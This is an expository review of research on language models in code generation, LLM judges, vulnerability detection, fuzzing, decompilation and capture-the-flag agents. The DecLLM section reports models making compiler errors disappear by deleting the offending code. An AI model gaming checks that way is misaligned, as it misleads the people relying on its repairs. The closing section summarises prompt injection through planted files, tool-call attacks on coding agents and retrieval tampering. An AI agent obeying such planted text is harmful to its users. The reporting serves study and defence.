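A failed test does not show what went wrong. In code generation, the wording of the request is an obvious possible cause, but its effect is hard to isolate. Difficult problems may have both longer descriptions and worse solutions, which would make long descriptions look harmful even if they were not. In *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of wording and difficulty by deliberately changing the wording. Ji presented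 a later paper on the subject at ISSTA in 2025.

In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 rewrote programming problems in particular styles, such as shorter or more formal, or from the point of view of a student or programmer. GPT-Neo, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote code for them. The researchers measured up to 255 features of the language, such as the variety of words, and ten properties of the code, such as the share of tests it passed. An algorithm inferred a graph of which variables influence which. From the graph they estimated the average treatment effect of each style:

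ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

Y is a property of the code, X is 1 if the rewrite uses the style and 0 if it does not, and E is the average. The "do" means that somebody sets X rather than observing it, so the difficulty of the problem cannot cause the difference.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, longer and more formal descriptions made the code less similar to the reference solutions, and shorter and more fluent ones made it more similar. Ji and colleagues advise treating the model as an "ignorant idler" and keeping requests short and simple. The evidence doesn't fully support this advice, because code can differ from the reference and still be correct. In the team's pilot study, longer descriptions raised the test pass rate by about one percentage point, and shorter ones lowered it slightly.

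The evidence for the causal graph is also weaker than it looks. The researchers checked the graph by how well it predicted the properties of the code, and it usually predicted them well, but earlier in the same paper they give an example of a model that predicts perfectly and still gets the causes wrong. Their most convincing finding doesn't depend on the graph. When they changed a request from counting lowercase letters to counting uppercase ones, GPT-Neo wrote the same program as before, probably because it had memorized the solution.

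In *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the group applied causal analysis to systems in which several agents write software together. One agent might analyze the requirements, a second design the program and a third write the code. If the code fails, the mistake may lie in any of the documents the agents passed to one another. The group examined 100 failures of MetaGPT, a widely used system of this kind, and traced 83 to a flawed intermediate document. Correcting the document by hand fixed 78 of those.

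CAM automates the search by working backwards from successes. It divides the intermediate documents into 12 features, such as the statement of the problem, the data structures and the choice of programming language. For a problem that the system solves, CAM has a language model replace one feature with a plausible but wrong version, then lets the system finish. If the code still works, CAM tries combinations of up to five features. It scores each feature f over all problems P:

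FR(f) = (1/|P|) × the sum of (1/|S|)² over every combination S that contains f and breaks the code

A combination of features that breaks the code counts only if leaving any one of them intact would prevent the break. A feature that can break the code alone scores 1 for that problem, and a feature that can break it only together with one other feature scores 1/4.

The problem statement and the data structures were among the five most important features in all 12 pairings of models and datasets. In 79% of the combinations that included the programming language, a wrong choice of language did harm only together with another error, so checking each document separately would miss such failures. CAM's rankings agreed well with those of human annotators.

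Improving the three highest-ranked features fixed 73.6% of a sample of failures, compared with 27.8% for three features chosen at random. Lyu and colleagues also report that removing two to four unimportant features cuts the text the agents generate by up to a third with little or no loss in performance. This holds for most of the easier datasets, but on competitive programming problems, removing four features reduced the number solved by 9% to 18%. Using different models for different stages raised the share of problems solved from 11.8% to 12.6%, a gain presented in the paper as a 7.3% improvement.

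### Judges that favor a position

Lyu and colleagues also asked language models to find the document responsible for each failure. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 41% of the time. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers still often use models instead, including in the group's own jailbreak benchmark, GuidedBench.

A common method is to show a model two answers and ask which is better. Many models tend to favor whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. This is called position bias, and a metamorphic test exposes it easily. Swapping the two answers should leave the verdict unchanged:

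judge(question, answer 1, answer 2) = judge(question, answer 2, answer 1)

In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked language models directly which of two answers was better, showing each pair in both orders. Claude 2 preferred the same answer in both orders only 28% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

Their remedy, PORTIA, imitates how people compare long texts piece by piece. It splits both answers into the same number of parts of roughly equal length, always cutting at the end of a sentence, or at a suitable break if the answer contains code. It then shows the judge the first part of each answer, then the second part of each, and so on, without omitting or reordering anything within an answer. If swapping the answers still changes the verdict, PORTIA switches to the cuts that give the matching parts the most words in common, and the judge compares the answers again.

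With PORTIA, Claude 2's consistency on the direct question rose from 28% to 83%, and GPT-4's from 93% to 97%. Across six models and 11,520 comparisons, the average relative improvement in consistency was 47%. But the gains varied, and Qwen's consistency rose only from 8% to 9% when it had to place its preference on a numerical scale. PORTIA also gets a second attempt when the first fails, which ordinary judging does not, so part of the gain may come from trying twice.

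A judge can be consistent but useless, for example if it calls every comparison a tie, so Li and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with those of five people. GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with the people more often than GPT-4 did on its own, and it cost about a tenth as much to run.

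## How well do language models do security work, and what weaknesses do they bring?

In security work, a language model's output can often be checked more reliably than by asking another model. A compiler rejects broken code, a crash proves that an input triggered a bug, and a competition server accepts only the right answer. Wang's group has built systems for fuzzing, decompilation and security competitions around such checks. The group has also studied the harder problem of checking a model's explanation of why code is vulnerable.

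### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model that looks for vulnerabilities reads code, classifies it as vulnerable or safe, and usually explains why. An auditor needs the explanation to fix the flaw. If the model flags a vulnerable program but points to the wrong line, the auditor may change that line and leave the actual flaw unfixed.

An early study, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), found mismatches between models' verdicts and their reasoning. The two agreed in the vast majority of cases, but every model sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong verdict, and some correct verdicts had wrong reasons.

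Evaluations of these detectors have mostly ignored the explanations, according to *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025). The researchers behind *Beyond True or False* (2026) score them separately, using three values for each piece of code:

- G is 1 if the code is vulnerable and 0 if it is a patched version.
- P is 1 if the model calls the code vulnerable and 0 if it does not.
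- R is MATCH if the model's reasoning fits the true flaw and MISMATCH if it does not.

Ordinary accuracy compares only whether a program is vulnerable (G) with whether the model flags it (P), so a vulnerable program flagged for the wrong reason (G = 1, P = 1, R = MISMATCH) counts as a success. The team had GPT-5 judge 4,560 explanations from ten models and also did a manual analysis.

Even a correct explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its verdict. A model might flag a function because it resembles a famous bug and then describe the flaw correctly. An auditor who reads the description will assume the model analyzed the code, and may trust it too much on an unfamiliar program. Jialai Wang, Shuai Wang and five others address this problem in *Are Reasoning Traces Faithful in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection?*, which Shuai Wang's HKUST homepage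 lists for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference.

One way to test faithfulness is to change something and see whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation is a missing length check, adding the check should change the verdict. Other methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words, or use a second model to judge the reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang) compared eleven such methods on more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models. Experts had labeled over 300 of the pieces unfaithful. In October 2026, *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* introduced VERA, a structured way to audit what models write about vulnerabilities.

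Han Liu led a related 2025 benchmark of access-control flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. An access-control flaw lets anyone use a function meant only for certain users, such as the contract's owner. The program does not crash when this happens, so to find the flaw, a detector has to infer who the programmer intended to have access.

### Scripts that write test files

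Success is simpler to recognize in fuzzing, because a crash needs no explanation. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, starts from sample files, makes many small changes to their bytes and keeps the changed files that make the program run code it hasn't run before.

Fuzzing with small random changes works badly for complicated formats. Turning on LZW compression in a TIFF image, for instance, adds a large block of data and changes sizes and positions recorded elsewhere in the file. Random changes are very unlikely to get all of these right at once, so the fuzzer rarely reaches the code that handles such images.

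Language models have learned a lot about file formats, but asking one to generate every test file is impractical. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, calculated that generating a million images at ten seconds each would take 115 days and cost $40,000 at the price they quote for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. DALL-E also produced only a few common formats, which did not include TIFF.

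Their system, G²Fuzz, instead has the model write short Python scripts that produce the files. The user only names a format. The model lists features that such files can have and writes a script for each, usually using existing software libraries. If a script fails, G²Fuzz returns the error message to the model for another attempt. AFL++ then changes the resulting files as usual. When AFL++ stops reaching new code, G²Fuzz prompts the model to add another feature to a script or to imitate an earlier change that helped.

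The savings come from using the model rarely. Once a script exists, running it adds no model fees, and AFL++ makes the small changes far faster than a model could. A day of fuzzing one program cost about $0.12 on average with GPT-3.5 and $4 to $13 with GPT-4. When a model made all the changes, the cost was $15 to $19 per program, and the fuzzer often tested less than 1% as many inputs.

On ten programs, G²Fuzz with GPT-4 covered 59,642 edges (jumps between blocks of code), while the best setting of AFL++ covered 44,205. Most of that 35% lead comes from the video tool ffmpeg, and without it the lead is 15%. G²Fuzz also found 143 bugs to AFL++'s 111, but 24 of the 32 extra bugs were in a single PDF converter. A different setting of AFL++ covered far more of that converter's code than G²Fuzz did, though it found fewer bugs there.

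The researchers also ran the fuzzers on the latest versions of the software. G²Fuzz found ten bugs and the best AFL++ setting found five. Three of the ten have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws.

G²Fuzz depends on what the available libraries can do. Of the 34 formats tested, 23 had a library that could generate complete files. On the archive program 7-Zip, G²Fuzz found six bugs, while a competing tool called Fuzztruction found eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited Python libraries for zip files. G²Fuzz cannot yet handle custom formats, such as one a company has invented for its own software.

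### Decompiled code that compiles again

Most of the code that commercial decompilers such as IDA Pro recover from ordinary C programs does not recompile, unlike the models recovered by BTD, the group's decompiler for neural networks. Experienced analysts need between 90 minutes and eight hours to fix one program by hand, according to earlier research cited in *DecLLM* (Wong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *DecLLM* uses language models to make these repairs.

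DecLLM compiles the decompiler's output and passes any error messages to the model, which rewrites the code. Once the code compiles, DecLLM runs it on test cases, compares its results with the original program's, and uses AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. The model receives a report of any problems and tries again, up to 15 times. Finally, AFL++ generates more inputs to look for differences between the two programs.

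Models often made an error disappear by deleting the code that caused it. DecLLM therefore checks for functions the model has emptied and restores them. This check caught 696 deletions in the main test, which used 300 solutions to programming contests.

| Method | Programs that compiled and passed all tests |
|---|---|
| Fixed repair rules | 8% |
| LLM4Decompile-Ref, a model trained for decompilation | 17.3% |
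| GPT-3.5 with error messages, but without the deletion and memory checks | 45% |
| DecLLM with GPT-3.5 | 74% |
| DecLLM with GPT-4 | 78.3% |

The checks around the model made much more difference than the choice between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But DecLLM's lead over LLM4Decompile-Ref depends heavily on which programs are tested. On a benchmark from LLM4Decompile-Ref's developers, DecLLM repaired 67% and LLM4Decompile-Ref 64%.

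The contest programs were short, averaging 113 lines. Wong and colleagues also tried Coreutils, a collection of 108 standard Unix tools. With GPT-4, 60 of them (56%) worked fully. The paper's overall rate of 70% also includes 13 programs that crashed and three that behaved wrongly.

Of the 32 tools that still did not compile, ten failed because the decompiler had confused data with addresses, the same problem that Uroboros had in 2015. In one example, the decompiler mistook the two characters "-c" for the address 632D, so the code referred to a variable that did not exist. A model given only the decompiler's output is unlikely to detect such a mistake.

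Two programs can pass all the same tests and still behave differently. Fuzzing exposed three repaired contest programs that differed from the originals, and DecLLM could not fix any of them. In *PCodeTrans*, Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier systems for aiming only at readability or for evaluating repaired code without running it. DecLLM does run the code, but it can correct only the faults that its test inputs reveal.

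Recovered code that compiles is useful because many security tools cannot analyze compiled programs. One such tool, CodeQL, searches source code for patterns of known flaws. In a standard test suite, it found 100 of 300 vulnerabilities in the original source code. Wong and colleagues then compiled the programs and used DecLLM to recover their code. In the recovered code, CodeQL found 69 of the same 100 vulnerabilities, and the other 31 after the researchers adapted its search rules. It also raised 22 false alarms, compared with almost none on the original code. Most of the flaws it missed in the recovered code were due to CodeQL's own limits, since it had also missed 200 of the 300 in the original source.

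Wong also led BinRAG, a 2026 decompilation system based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. BinRAG also uses predictions of the names that compilation removed and information about how functions call one another. In the DecLLM paper, Wong and colleagues had suggested using retrieval to recognize standard library functions, whose code can make a decompiled program up to 16 times longer. Models do worse on long inputs.

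Better output does not necessarily help a skilled person. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of people who reverse-engineered software with language models in 2024 and 2025, experts performed almost the same with a model as without one. Details the models invented sometimes made the experts worse at finding vulnerabilities.

### Knowing a technique and applying it

In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, studied where models fail at this. (The first author is Zimo Ji, not Zhenlan Ji, who led the work on function calling and agents' plans.)

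The team collected 1,084 write-ups in which players explain how they solved past challenges. GPT-4 extracted the techniques and turned them into 1,996 multiple-choice questions. The team then asked the same questions without the options. Five undergraduate players answered a sample of both kinds of question.

| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
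| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| Undergraduate players | 63.3% | 32.7% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that models know the techniques but struggle to match them to a particular situation. The scores alone only weakly support this. Multiple-choice questions allow guessing and elimination, while an open answer counted as correct only if it would have worked unchanged. The students' scores also fell by about half, so much of the drop may come from the question format.

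The results on real challenges are better evidence. An existing agent solved 39 of 100. It found the vulnerability but not the flag in nine more, and it never found a valid approach in the other 52. The multiple-choice scores suggest that the models knew many of the techniques involved, so recognizing which one applied was probably a large part of the difficulty. The logs of earlier agents also show that many could not install a missing software library or debug a script they had written.

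The team's agent, CTFAgent, addresses both kinds of failure. It searches the collected techniques twice, first for a vulnerability that resembles the code in the challenge and then for ways to exploit it. It also gives the model a better decompiler and a command line it can use interactively, as a person would.

CTFAgent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 73 of the 100 challenges. It solved 59 without the retrieved techniques and 61 without the improved tools. With OpenAI's o1-preview, it solved 11 of the remaining 27. On a harder set of 200 challenges, it solved 18, compared with 8 for an earlier system. It would have placed in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams in picoCTF 2024, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Its collection of techniques came from write-ups from more than 700 competitions over five years. Some of those write-ups may cover challenges in the test sets, in which case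 part of the gain came from looking up known solutions.

Many of CTFAgent's failed attempts ran out of turns. When its first idea did not work, it sometimes wrote irrelevant text, such as comments on the significance of capture-the-flag competitions, even when it had already identified another vulnerability to try.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. They are far weaker than those of late 2026, which find serious flaws in widely used software and often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Competition organizers now worry that models are too capable. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) draws on interviews and on case studies in cryptography, web security and attacks on compiled programs to look for ways to keep the contests fair.

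### Misuse, copying and misled agents

Attackers can also use tools that find flaws for defenders. Ji and colleagues published their questions but give CTFAgent only to researchers at recognized institutions, after a review. Zhang and colleagues write that they restrict access to G²Fuzz to prevent misuse, but their paper links to public copies of the tool's code.

Companies that sell access to a model face a different risk, because customers can use its answers to train a competing model. Wang and colleagues trained SelfDefend's small detectors on GPT-4's replies, which shows that this can work for a narrow skill. According to Wang's HKUST homepage, Zongjie Li led a 2024 study of whether outsiders can extract a model's specialized coding abilities and a 2025 paper on extracting the private data that a company has used to adapt a model.

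In 2023, Li had proposed watermarks as a defense for models that write code. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's output. If a competitor's model reproduces the pattern, the owner has evidence of copying. But the watermark does not stop anyone from collecting the answers, and a copier could try to remove it by rewriting the code before training on it. Yudong Gao led a 2026 paper on watermarks for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. These watermarks rely on which parts each word passes through.

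Coding agents add a risk because they can run commands and they read files and web pages as well as the user's request. Text that an attacker plants in a file may lead an agent to make changes on the user's computer, and a guardrail that inspects only the user's request would miss that text. Yuchong Xie led a 2026 security assessment that attacks coding agents through the way they call tools.

Attackers can also exploit retrieval. Even without an attack, CTFAgent sometimes retrieved a technique that did not fit the challenge, which misled the model. In *DisarmRAG* (2026), Yanbo Dai, Wang and three colleagues study an attack that tampers with the component selecting the retrieved material so that the model stops correcting its own mistakes.
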